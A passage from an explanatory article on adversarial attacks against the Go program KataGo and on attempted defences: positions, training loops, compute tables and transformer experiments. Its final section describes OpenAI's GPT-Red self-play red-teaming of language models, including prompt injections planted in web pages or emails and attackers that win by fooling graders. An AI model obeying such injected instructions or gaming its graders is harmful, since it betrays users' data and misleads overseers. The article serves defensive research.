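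The attack relies on a rule called positional superko, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier arrangement of the board. In the decisive sequence:

1. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, leaving both open to capture.
2. The adversary captures the two stones by placing one of its own.
3. KataGo needs to recapture that stone, but doing so would restore the board to how it looked before the first step, so the rule forbids it.
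4. A group of the adversary's stones that had been dead can now live, and KataGo loses the territory around it.

KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids, so its mistake was not due to missing information. Giving away the stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule, and an amateur could avoid the loss by connecting the threatened stones.

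The adversary did not learn this strategy immediately. At one stage of training, 59% of its games reached the move limit, and the program scored the unfinished board. The researchers worried that the adversary was learning to stall in positions that would score well if the game stopped but would lose if play continued. Counting games that reached the limit as losses reduced their share to 22%, and then penalising them more heavily than any ordinary loss reduced it to zero.

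Deeper search defended better against the gift attack than against the ring attacks. The gift adversary's success fell sharply above 1,024 visits. The damage comes soon after the gift, so KataGo can find it by searching that part of the board a little further. In a ring attack, the decisive mistake can come long before the capture.

The gift attack also didn't transfer to some other networks. It won no games against the 2022 KataGo network, even when that network examined only four positions per move. But the developer found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from these games, so the weakness may have existed before the defence. The adversary may have learned a way of reaching those positions that worked mainly against the December network.

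### More positions and another ring attack

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new adversaries to the training data. This again worked against those attacks. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against the May 2024 network. It learned to build a larger, longer ring around a larger inner group. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The researchers stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because games against deeper search required too much compute.

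Since the defence began, the May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much training as the May 2023 network. Yet the attack needed less additional training, 293 GPU-days instead of 1,155, and its win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 75%. This is evidence against the idea that more training with the same defence would soon make KataGo impractical to attack. But the comparison is not exact, because the later team had improved the attack by training it against KataGo with settings closer to those used in the tests.

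Human players could also use the new attacks. After studying the game records, Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with the larger ring on his third attempt, although KataGo examined 4,096 positions ("visits") per move. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the narrower ring at 512 visits. He managed the gift attack at one visit per move but failed at 256 and 512, perhaps because a person can't control where the program searches as precisely as the adversary can.

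These networks are not human-robust by Tseng and colleagues' definition, because an ordinary player could counter the attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring or refusing to make the gift. Pelrine won without running an adversary during the game, though he needed trained adversaries to learn how.

### Two ways to calculate the cost

The latest adversary took 3,671 GPU-days to train if the total includes every stage of its development. The original ring adversary accounts for 2,223, the training against defended networks in 2023 for 1,155, and the final stage for 293. The May 2024 KataGo network had taken an estimated 41,511 GPU-days to train. The full cost of the attack was therefore

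$$\frac{3{,}671}{41{,}511}\approx 9\%$$

of the cost of its victim. An attacker who already had the 2023 adversary needed only

$$\frac{293}{41{,}511}\approx 0.7\%.$$

The table gives both calculations for each new attack. The training figures come from Tseng and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them. "Added" means training beyond that of the adversary each attack started from.

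| KataGo network | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Total GPU-days | Total as a share of KataGo's | Added GPU-days | Added as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Ring | 97% at 4,096 visits | 2,223 | 10% | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | Ring | 47% at 4,096 visits | 3,378 | 13% | 1,155 | 4.5% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits | 4,476 | 13% | 1,098 | 3.3% |
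| December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 1,865 | 6% | 1,697 | 5.1% |
| May 2024 | Ring | 75% at 4,096 visits | 3,671 | 9% | 293 | 0.7% |

The total matters to someone starting from scratch, and it is the fairer figure for comparing KataGo with other defended agents. In terms of training-compute robustness, the last row means that an adversary can beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games with at most 9% of the compute used to train the network.

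The added compute is a bigger concern for KataGo's developer than for the attacker, who can train an existing adversary further whenever a new network stops it from winning. The May 2024 network took about 8,000 more GPU-days to train than the December 2023 network, while the attacker needed 293 GPU-days to beat the newer one. Most of KataGo's extra training served to improve its general play, so the 8,000 GPU-days can't all be counted as defence, but the attacker still needed little compute to keep up.

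The defence took little compute. KataGo used about 18,400 GPU-days between the last network before the defence and the one released in May 2024. If games from attack positions made up between 0.08% and 0.3% of this training and took as much compute as other games, they used roughly 15 to 55 GPU-days. The developer may therefore have used less compute on them than Tseng and colleagues used on the final attack. The defence stopped each known adversary but did not protect KataGo from the next one.

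Measuring an attack's compute as a percentage of KataGo's training compute can also understate a gain in robustness. A ring attack took a total of about 10% as much compute as KataGo's training before the defence and 9% in May 2024, but KataGo's training compute had almost doubled in the meantime. The attack therefore took 65% more GPU-days, and it won less often.

The increase in training compute is larger when adversaries with similar win rates are compared. An early version of the original adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits after about 750 GPU-days. The ring adversary that achieved the same result against the December 2023 network took 4,476 GPU-days in total, about six times as many. But part of that increase may be due to inefficient training. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network started from the same point and took 293 additional GPU-days instead of 1,098, and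 it also beat the December network more often at 65,536 visits.

Chance and training choices affect how much computing power an attack takes. The researchers had enough for only a few attempts, so the amounts in the table are upper bounds.

### What the results leave open for newer networks

The May 2024 network was the last and strongest of its size at the time of the experiments. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because doing so would have required substantial changes to the team's software. The win rates they report therefore can't be applied directly to the networks that players use in 2026.

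KataGo's strength did not protect its earlier networks, so greater strength alone would not be enough to make a newer one safe. A newer network could also do well against the published adversaries and still be vulnerable. The May 2024 network almost completely stopped two known attacks, but another 293 GPU-days of training then produced a successful new one.

Handicap matches that professionals win by normal play measure how much of a head start a strong human needs against the program. Pelrine, by contrast, gave the program nine stones and still won by exploiting a particular mistake that he could make it repeat.

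## KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer added attack positions to the training data only after someone had found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate attacks by generating them. In a method they call iterated adversarial training, they trained KataGo to beat an adversary, trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. The final network beat every adversary it had trained against, but each new adversary found another way to capture a ring.

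### The training loop

The loop started from the June 2022 KataGo network, which had no defence against ring attacks, and the original ring adversary. Call them $v_0$ and $a_0$. Round $n$ has two stages:

1. Train the victim $v_{n-1}$ further until its win rate against the latest adversary, $a_{n-1}$, levels off. The victim plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of $a_{n-1}$ and the rest against itself. The result is $v_n$.
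2. Freeze $v_n$ and train $a_{n-1}$ further against it. Stop when the adversary wins most games against a chosen depth of search, or when it has used up its compute budget. The result is $a_n$.

Attack games made up a far larger share of training than in KataGo's official run, and nobody had to choose positions by hand.

The 18% figure came from a preliminary experiment. The researchers trained copies of KataGo on recorded games, mixing self-play with games against the adversary in ten different proportions. When self-play supplied 80% or less of the data, the copies often became much weaker in ordinary play. When it supplied 95% or more, they learned to beat the adversary more slowly. The researchers settled on 90%. A self-play game provides twice as much data about choosing moves, because the network learns from both sides' moves, so playing 82% of games against itself gives

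$$\frac{2\times 0.82}{2\times 0.82+0.18}\approx 90\%.$$

Each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary when it examined 256 positions per move. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though amateurs can beat these adversaries. In the first round, the win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and the researchers continued training for another 47, hoping to reach 100%. In the last round, it stayed at about 97% throughout.

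### How to read the win-rate grid

Tseng and colleagues then played every adversary against every victim and recorded the adversary's win rates in a grid, with a row for each victim and a column for each adversary. The table below simplifies one corner of the grid to show which side usually wins when the victim examines at least 16 positions per move.

| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
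| $v_0$ | adversary | adversary | adversary | adversary |
| $v_1$ | victim | adversary | adversary | adversary |
| $v_2$ | victim | victim | adversary | adversary |
| $v_3$ | victim | victim | victim | adversary |

Each diagonal cell shows an adversary against the victim it trained to beat. The cell below shows the same adversary against the next victim, which has trained against it.

In the rest of the grid, victims beat all earlier adversaries, and adversaries generally beat all earlier victims, so neither side forgot much of what it had learned. When Guo and colleagues alternated between training a victim and an adversary, the strategies cycled even in matching pennies. If that had happened here, $v_3$ might have learned to beat $a_2$ but started losing to $a_0$ again, and adversaries would have won in the lower left of the table.

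The victims probably retained what they had learned about old attacks because they kept training on them. KataGo trains on random samples from a window of its most recent data, and this window grows as training continues. The victims' window began at 68 million training examples and was large enough to hold every game from the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues did not plan this, but they think it helped.

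The protection might not have lasted much longer. KataGo's training uses about 250,000 new rows per million steps, so the victims' 256 million steps would have filled about 64 million rows. At that rate, the earliest games would have started to leave the window within another round or two.

By the end of each round, the adversaries had discarded all data from earlier rounds, because a round's data left their smaller window within 132 million steps and even their shortest round lasted 150 million. They could still beat older victims, so the weaknesses they exploited probably existed before the defence, as the simulated runner's weakness to tripping did.

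The grid also shows that an attack can fail against an exploitable victim. The adversaries $a_5$, $a_6$ and $a_8$ did poorly against their own victims, $v_5$, $v_6$ and $v_8$, but $a_9$ beat all three victims, even when they examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on poor strategies.

The grid would show the same steady progress whether $v_9$ had one weakness left or thousands, so we cannot infer from it how close the victims were to being safe.

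### New attacks on the final network

Tseng and colleagues tested $v_9$ against three adversaries that it had not trained against. One was $a_9$, from the last round. An outside attacker could train $a_9$ the same way only if the defender released the earlier adversaries, so the researchers also trained two others, the atari adversary and the stall adversary, without using any of the intermediate victims.

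The table gives each adversary's win rate by the number of positions that $v_9$ examined per move. The last column is the adversary's total training compute divided by the victim's.

| Adversary | Starting point | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_9$ | $a_8$ | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | Early checkpoint that could not yet capture rings | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
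| Stall | Original ring adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The 26% figure covers the original ring adversary and all nine rounds of attack training. The victim's total also includes every adversary up to $a_8$, because the defender had to train them. Once $a_8$ was trained, $a_9$ took another 1,005 GPU-days, or 3.6% of the victim's total. The stall adversary took only 211 GPU-days beyond the original ring adversary, or 0.7% of the victim's total.

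The adversaries examined 600 positions per move, slightly more than $v_9$ did at 512 visits, but this does not explain their success. The stall adversary won just as often with 64 visits as with 600, and the atari adversary won 13% of games with no search at all.

Although the atari adversary's starting point could not capture rings, it learned a ring attack of its own. In Go, stones are in atari if the opponent can capture them on the next move, and this adversary leaves many of its own stones in that state. It also uses a shape called a bamboo joint, which consists of two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. If the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play at the other and keep the pairs connected. *Iterated adversarial training*, the team's page of annotated games, describes one win:

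1. By move 52, the adversary has led $v_9$ to form several bamboo joints.
2. By move 102, a large ring of the victim's stones has emerged.
3. The adversary spends more than 100 moves enclosing the ring.
4. It then threatens to split the joints. Each time, $v_9$ connects its stones and reduces the ring's liberties.
5. On move 222, $v_9$ makes a connection that leaves the whole ring open to capture, and the adversary takes it on the next move.

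An amateur could save the ring by capturing one of the adversary's many stones in atari.

The stall adversary passes on its first few turns. When it plays Black, $v_9$ could pass too and win at once because of White's extra points, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. Changing the setting defeats the adversary when it plays Black, but Tseng and colleagues expect that an adversary trained under the new setting would find a different ring attack.

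The purpose of the passes is unclear. They might produce positions with an unusual number of stones for that stage of the game, which KataGo would rarely have seen in training. They might also suit the adversary's tendency to build long groups near the edge. The ring that follows resembles the rings in the original attack.

### What the defence gained

The defence helped most clearly at high search. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended network. Against $v_9$ at the same visit count, the two independently trained adversaries won almost no games, and even $a_9$, which built on eight earlier rounds, won only 59%.

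There was no such gain at low search. The atari adversary won more than 60% of games against $v_9$ at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the undefended network. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, finding the new attacks took more compute than attacking an undefended KataGo, but for this adversary that is true only at higher search.

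Raising the victim's search from 256 to 1,024 visits required slightly more than four times the training compute, mostly because each game took longer. The atari adversary's progress then levelled off after a total of 1,401 GPU-days.

More training might have overcome this plateau. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search. Tseng and colleagues could not predict whether the atari adversary would do the same.

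They also could not explain why some attacks carry over to deeper search. Neither $a_9$ nor the two independent adversaries trained against more than 512 visits, yet $a_9$ won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. $a_9$ descended from an adversary that already worked at high search, which may have helped, but the stall adversary also descended from such an adversary and failed.

### The cost in ordinary strength

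The undefended network $v_0$ beats the defended network $v_9$ in 66% of games when both examine 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues put the difference at 107 Elo points. They estimate $v_9$'s rating at 5,017, far above 3,877, the highest rating any human had reached by May 2024.

$v_0$ is the stronger player and usually beats $v_9$, but it loses to the original adversary, which $v_9$ beats. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, KataGo's developer describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

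A perfect Go player would be both strong and robust, so the game does not force a choice between the two. $v_9$ lost strength because of how it was trained, and games against adversaries may not account for all of the loss. To simplify the experiment, the researchers also switched off several features of KataGo's normal self-play, including handicap games, and used only one set of rules. They did not train a control network with these changes but without the adversaries, so it is unclear how much of the loss the defence itself caused.

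### Why each defence left another attack

Finding attacks took far more compute than learning to stop them. The next table lists the training compute for each round in GPU-days and the deepest search the adversary faced in training.

| Round | Victim | Adversary | Deepest search faced (visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
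| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. The researchers suspect that a poor choice of early opponents wasted 420 GPU-days in the fourth round. No victim trained against $a_9$, so its 1,005 GPU-days went towards testing the defence. Excluding both amounts, the adversaries still took 13 times as much compute as the victims.

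Limited compute reduced the quality of the attacks as well as their number. From the sixth round, the researchers no longer expected to reach high search within their compute budget, so they planned shorter attack runs. They acknowledge that a victim may learn little from training against a weak adversary.

Each round also produced only one adversary, and once an adversary has a winning strategy, training does little to make it find a second. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that programs trained to attack language models also narrow their range of strategies, and that their attacks vary more when each attacker trains against several defenders. The KataGo adversaries always faced versions of a single victim.

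All nine adversaries captured rings, but the stones inside the ring varied:

- $a_1$ built a small living group there.
- $a_2$ built a very large one.
- $a_4$ to $a_6$ first claimed an area of the board, then let the victim enter it and cut off a small group.
- $a_7$ and $a_8$ used kos, which are positions where the rules prevent a player from recapturing a stone immediately.
- $a_9$ ended up with a diamond of four stones.

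Despite these differences, a person who knows how to beat one of the attacks would almost certainly know how to beat the others. The victims learned to resist each version, but their training did not prepare them well enough for the next one.

The victims' defences generalised to some extent. Tseng and colleagues tested the victims against an adversary from outside the loop, which had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network. Each victim up to $v_4$ resisted it better than the one before, although none had trained against it. Resistance did not improve after $v_4$, but the outside adversary won only 5% of games against $v_9$.

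KataGo's official network did worse in the reverse test. $a_9$ had trained only against victims in the loop, yet it won 66% of games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Nine rounds of attacks may therefore have given broader protection than KataGo's hand-written positions. But $a_9$ had trained for longer than the outside adversary, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the defence.

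### Whether more attacks would be enough

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an earlier online post, describes two explanations for KataGo's losses. The program might handle rings correctly except for one or two errors that adversarial training could remove, or it might have so many errors that someone could always train a new adversary. After nine rounds, the first explanation looks unlikely for ring attacks.

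KataGo's developer expects many errors because fights over a ring can differ in many ways. He says an adversary settles on one or two of the situations that KataGo misjudges without finding the rest. He therefore puts little weight on which of these situations a particular adversary uses.

Four of the differences he mentions give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. The ring may contain no eye, a small eye or a large one. Its stones may be solidly or loosely connected. The group inside may be dead, alive or unsettled. The ring may be racing to capture an outside group, trying to make eyes, or both. Counting each group's liberties, kos and rings within rings would give more combinations. The loop trained against only nine adversaries, though many combinations may share a weakness, so 54 is not an estimate of how many attacks exist.

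Tseng and colleagues are more hopeful. Because defending against any fixed attack took so little compute, they suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program.

The two views are compatible. The developer points out that ordinary capturing races are also extremely varied. KataGo handles most of them well because, unlike large rings, they come up often in self-play. If training included enough ring fights, with enough variety, the network might learn a general method for them too. The disagreement is over how many examples that would take, and nine rounds are too few to settle it.

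The present method takes too much compute to produce a very large collection of attacks. An average round took 31 GPU-days of defence training and 568 GPU-days of attack training. At those rates, learning to resist 1,000 attacks would take about 31,000 GPU-days, somewhat more than training the original KataGo network took. Finding those attacks would take 568,000 GPU-days, about 26 times the compute used to train that network.

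The total would be lower if defending against some attacks also protected against others. New attacks should then become harder to find as the collection grows. The compute figures in the table cannot show whether this happened, because the researchers changed their stopping rules and the adversaries' training settings between rounds.

### Proposals for a better defence

Tseng and colleagues recommend faster ways to find varied attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for situations that an agent handles badly and does not need to train an adversary. It uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different solutions instead of only the best one.

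In Go, a method like this could look for positions that KataGo misjudges and add them to its training, as the developer did by hand. A defender needs only the position, which is easier to find than a full strategy for reaching it. But some of those positions might never arise in a game, and the search would need a reliable way to recognise KataGo's mistakes without relying on KataGo's own evaluation, which is often wrong in these positions.

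Latent adversarial training disturbs the signals inside the network and trains it to behave well anyway, so it would not require searching for positions. Wang and colleagues found that a few channels in one layer respond strongly to a completed ring, so those channels may be a good place to start.

It is hard to decide what the network should learn from a disturbance. A single stone can determine whether a ring exists and who wins, so the correct evaluation sometimes changes sharply after a small change in the position. Training the network to give the same answer regardless could make it worse at recognising rings. Tseng and colleagues suggested this approach but did not test it.

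They also propose PSRO and the method behind DeepNash. PSRO would train each adversary against a mixture of victims, which might encourage attacks that work more widely. But it would still have to train a new best response in every round, which was already the most compute-intensive part of the loop. DeepNash's method keeps self-play from cycling. The grid shows little sign of cycling, so the method would not address the main problem unless it also led KataGo to play many more ring fights.

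The last proposal is to let the victim keep learning while people use it. All the attacks on $v_9$ targeted a frozen network. A defender who could train on the adversary's games would have an advantage, because a victim learned to beat each adversary with far less compute than the next attack required.

Like a limit on queries, this would work best for a program that stays on the defender's own servers. Otherwise, the defender sees an attack only when someone uses it. The update would also come too late to prevent the first losses. That may be acceptable in online Go, but not where a single failure does serious harm.

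## Go programs with transformer networks

The third defence that Tseng and colleagues tested was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind most language models. The cyclic attack had worked on KataGo and five other strong programs, all of which probably use convolutional networks. These networks build up their evaluation from local patterns, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this leads them to misjudge large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might not make the same mistake.

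### Local patterns and global attention

In a convolutional layer, the new value at each point depends on the old values in a small square around it, usually 3 by 3. Information therefore travels one point per layer and needs 18 layers to cross a full-sized board. In a transformer's attention layer, each point $i$ draws on every point $j$ at once:

$$z_i=\sum_{j} a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

Here $v_j$ is the information held at point $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight it receives at point $i$. The weights add up to 1, and the network recalculates them for each board position. One side of a ring can therefore affect the calculation for the opposite side within a single layer.

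Small networks' limited reach across the board can explain some of their weaknesses. KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that a network with six blocks has too few layers to process the whole board at once, and may be unusually weak in fights between very large groups. A standard block has two convolutional layers, so six blocks can carry information only 12 points across the board.

But the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues first attacked had 40 blocks, enough to carry information across the board four times. KataGo's developer says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that early in the project he added a way to combine information from the whole board within one layer. So limits on how far information could travel do not alone explain why KataGo misjudged rings. Convolution might still make a faulty local method easier to learn than one that recognises rings.

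### A transformer trained by self-play

Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer, a design that comes from image recognition, with a procedure similar to KataGo's. The network learned only from games against itself. Earlier transformer-based Go programs had learned from games played by people or convolutional programs, and could have picked up mistakes from those games.

Training the transformer took 563 V100 GPU-days, about 2.6% as much as training the original KataGo victim. The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker with the same amount of computation per move. With 32,768 visits, however, its estimated rating was 3,877, level with the highest any human had reached.

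The researchers also arranged three games against professionals, described in *Vision transformer*, their page of annotated games. With 65,536 visits per move, the program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan. Li won the first after playing the Flying Dagger, the difficult opening that KataGo had learned from specially chosen positions, which were not included in the transformer's training. The program won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the opening. Changing the network therefore did not remove another known weakness of Go programs trained by self-play.

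### The attack on the transformer

The original ring adversary had never trained against a transformer, yet it won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits, close to its win rate against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. In eight sample games, chosen to include four wins and four losses, it won by 87 to 131 points and lost by 262 to 338. Losing by most of the board shows that its wins don't come from general skill at Go.

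Tseng and colleagues then trained this adversary further against the transformer. It won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, a setting they consider superhuman. It usually built small groups inside the ring and left little open space on the board. One of its wins went as follows:

1. The adversary claimed the centre on move 17 and had formed its inner group by move 49.
2. The transformer surrounded that group, completing a ring on move 248, while the adversary enclosed the ring from outside.
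3. On move 255, the transformer captured the inner group, which would normally help save the ring.
4. The adversary played back into the empty space and formed a new inner group.
5. By move 283 the ring was lost, and the adversary removed it on move 335.

Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits by playing a ring attack himself. He kept many liberties for his surrounding groups, so the transformer could save its ring only if it detected the danger early. It resigned after 244 moves.

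The adversary's training took 2,632 GPU-days, 4.7 times as many as its victim's. Training the original ring adversary took 2,223 of these, and the further training took 409, or 73% of the victim's total.

This attack used a lot of compute by the training-compute standard. Someone with 2,632 GPU-days might have beaten the transformer simply by training a better Go program, so the evidence of an exploit comes from how the adversary won and from Pelrine's success with the same plan. The percentage is high partly because the transformer received little training. The additional 409 GPU-days equal about 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 KataGo network.

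The transformer misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. Against KataGo, the original adversary had set up rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12. These tests are not equivalent, because a network may misjudge rings that an adversary cannot create during a game. Still, the result does not suggest that attention solved the problem for smaller rings.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, but they say a much deeper transformer or some other architecture might solve it. Their experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolution. They did not train a convolutional network of equal strength on the same budget and attack it in the same way, so convolution may still make a difference.

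### ResTNet combines both types of network

Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), kept most of the convolution and added attention at intervals, calling the result ResTNet. To find a good arrangement, they trained six-block networks for 9-by-9 Go, each on a million self-play games. Each network then played 2,000 games against four KataGo networks with two seconds per move. The table gives some of the results, with C for a convolutional block and T for a transformer block.

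| Arrangement | Time to evaluate a position (milliseconds) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| CCCCCC | 3.1 | 54.6% |
| CCCCCT | 3.7 | 56.0% |
| CCCCTT | 4.2 | 51.8% |
| CCTCCT | 4.6 | 60.8% |
| TCCCCT | 4.6 | 43.9% |
| TTTTTT | 8.1 | 39.9% |

The order of the blocks mattered as much as the number of transformer blocks. Ju and colleagues suggest that a network needs to extract local patterns before it combines them across the board. The all-transformer network was also at a disadvantage because it had less than half as many adjustable weights as the convolutional one, and it took 2.6 times as long to evaluate a position, so it could search less in two seconds.

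On the full-sized board, a hybrid network with its blocks arranged CCCTCCTCCT (C for convolutional, T for transformer) won 60.9% of games against four small KataGo networks, while a network of ten convolutional blocks won 53.6%. To save computation, both were trained on a million games by high-ranked human players instead of on self-play.

Ju and colleagues then tested both networks on 24 of the original adversary's games against KataGo, all of which contained a ring. Each network predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid.

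A network that always answered 0, meaning no opinion, would have an error of 1. The convolutional network did much worse than that, and the hybrid did about the same. But a network that was completely right about 73% of rings and completely wrong about the other 27% would also have an error of about 1.07, because a completely wrong answer has an error of 4.

The second possibility fits the games better. Both networks played the original adversary from openings that were taken from the 24 games and already contained a ring. In 30 games from each opening, the adversary succeeded in 70% of its attacks on the convolutional network and 24% of its attacks on the hybrid.

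The hybrid also did better with ladders, in which one player chases a group in a zigzag that can cross the board. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small additional output to predict whether the group would escape. Accuracy was 59% with the convolutional network and 80% with the hybrid, so the hybrid's internal signals held more of the information needed to follow ladders.

Attention may have helped so much partly because the networks were shallow. Ten convolutional blocks have about 20 layers, barely enough to carry information from one side of the board to the other. Adding attention to a network as deep as KataGo's might help less.

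### Why the results do not conflict

Ju and colleagues measured how well the hybrid ResTNet resisted an existing adversary, which had trained against KataGo. They did not train a new adversary against ResTNet, and they leave tests with other adversarial strategies to future work.

The next table shows both experiments. Their win rates against the original adversary are not comparable, because Tseng and colleagues' games began from an empty board and Ju and colleagues' began with a ring on the board.

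| | Tseng and colleagues' transformer | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 16 transformer layers | 7 convolutional and 3 transformer blocks |
| Training | Its own self-play games | Human games |
| Original adversary's success | 2.5% | 24% |
| Success after further training against the network | 78% | Not tested |

If Tseng and colleagues had tested only the original adversary, their transformer would have looked robust too. Attention may well help a network judge rings, as Ju and colleagues' results suggest, without removing every error that a new adversary could exploit, as Tseng and colleagues' results suggest.

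A fair test of ResTNet would be to train new adversaries against both the hybrid and its convolutional counterpart, using the same compute for each. If the adversaries needed much more compute to beat the hybrid, its advantage would extend beyond the known attack.

### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo added transformer networks in 2026. According to its release notes, they are generally much stronger than the previous design with the same amount of computation. In contrast, Tseng and colleagues' earlier transformer was weaker than a convolutional network with the same computation per move.

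The new networks quickly came into ordinary use. AI Sensei announced in *Transformers are here* that its Go analysis service had switched to the strongest of them. The company reports better analysis at almost the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. But it sells this analysis, gives no figures, and does not mention rings.

No published test appears to show how these networks evaluate large rings or perform against a new adversary. They are much stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so its 78% loss rate cannot be used to estimate theirs. If the new networks were trained on KataGo's data, which includes ring positions, a good score on known rings could come from those examples rather than the architecture.

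### Self-play or deep learning in general

Since convolution is not a necessary cause of the vulnerability, Tseng and colleagues suspect either AlphaZero-style self-play training or deep learning more generally. They lean towards self-play because it may discourage exploration. If both players wrongly believe that a ring is safe, neither has a reason to attack it, so the mistake may go unpunished.

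Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games, yet it misjudged most of the rings, which suggests that self-play alone is not to blame. Large rings are rare in both human and self-play games. However, the network was small and shallow, so a stronger one trained on human games might not fail in the same way.

The developer's interview with Go Magic describes a shortcut that could mislead any kind of network. Players often judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false, because the stones around it are not securely connected and the opponent can eventually force their owner to fill it in. When the group forms a ring, those stones may be connected around the ring, which makes the eye real. The shortcut works so well in ordinary positions that training gives even a transformer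 little reason to learn this exception.

People also find this exception confusing at first, but the developer says they usually understand it after a brief explanation, whereas networks seem to need many examples. He says nobody knows how to make a network reliable in all such cases, even with ring positions added to its training data. On his account, self-play contributes to the problem by producing too few rings, and the way networks learn explains why adding examples still leaves gaps.

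An experiment could separate these causes by training convolutional and transformer networks of similar strength, some on ordinary self-play and some on games with many varied ring fights. Researchers would use the same amount of compute to attack each network. If training on ring fights made both types much harder to beat, the shortage of examples would be the main cause. If both types remained easy to beat even after this training, the cause would more likely be how neural networks generalise.

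## Language models trained in self-play against attackers

People also attack language models by writing text that leads a model to break its developer's rules. Some developers now use self-play to prepare models for these attacks. One model, the attacker, writes the text and earns a reward when another model, the defender, fails. The defender earns a reward for resisting, and both keep learning. The largest published example is *GPT-Red*, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

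OpenAI trained mainly against prompt injections, which are instructions that conflict with what the model's developer or user wants. An indirect injection appears in material the model reads during a task. For example, a web page or email might contain an instruction to send private data to a stranger. A direct injection comes from a user trying to override the developer. Researchers also train against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful help that a model should refuse.

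### What changes outside a board game

Go has rules that determine which moves are legal and who wins, but an attacker that writes text has no such rules, so researchers must decide what counts as a fair attack. OpenAI's attacker could usually change only one tool result, or a few files that an outsider might plausibly control. Programs and other language models checked each attack, and invalid attacks received no reward. Without these checks, the attacker could have learned to win by altering parts of the task that no real attacker can reach.

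Deciding who won is also harder. Some of OpenAI's tasks have rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, but others need a language model as judge. Both kinds of grader make mistakes, and an attacker gets the same reward for fooling the grader as for fooling the defender. OpenAI's attackers often exploited ambiguous rules, where the grader could mark a reasonable answer as a violation.

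Unlike a Go program, which can't win by declining to play, a language model could withstand almost any attack by refusing every request. Its reward therefore has to depend on usefulness too. In OpenAI's prompt-injection tasks, the defender must ignore the planted instructions and also finish its original task. The rewards need not sum to zero, because both sides fail if the defender resists the attack but botches its task. The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy gives in a two-player zero-sum game therefore doesn't automatically apply.

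### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Each round of training went through these steps:

1. The training program picks a task and a defender.
2. It chooses a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal for the attack.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it.
4. The attacker submits a final version, which earns nothing if it breaks the constraints.
5. The defender carries on with its task from the point where it reads the attack.
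6. Graders check whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender completed its task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The third step gives the attacker roughly gray-box access. It receives the defender's responses, and often the probability the defender assigned to each word, but not the weights. OpenAI's researchers found that refining an attack over successive queries worked better than using the same number of queries for independent attempts.

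GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computation as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. The defenders it trained against included earlier OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5.

### Several defenders instead of one

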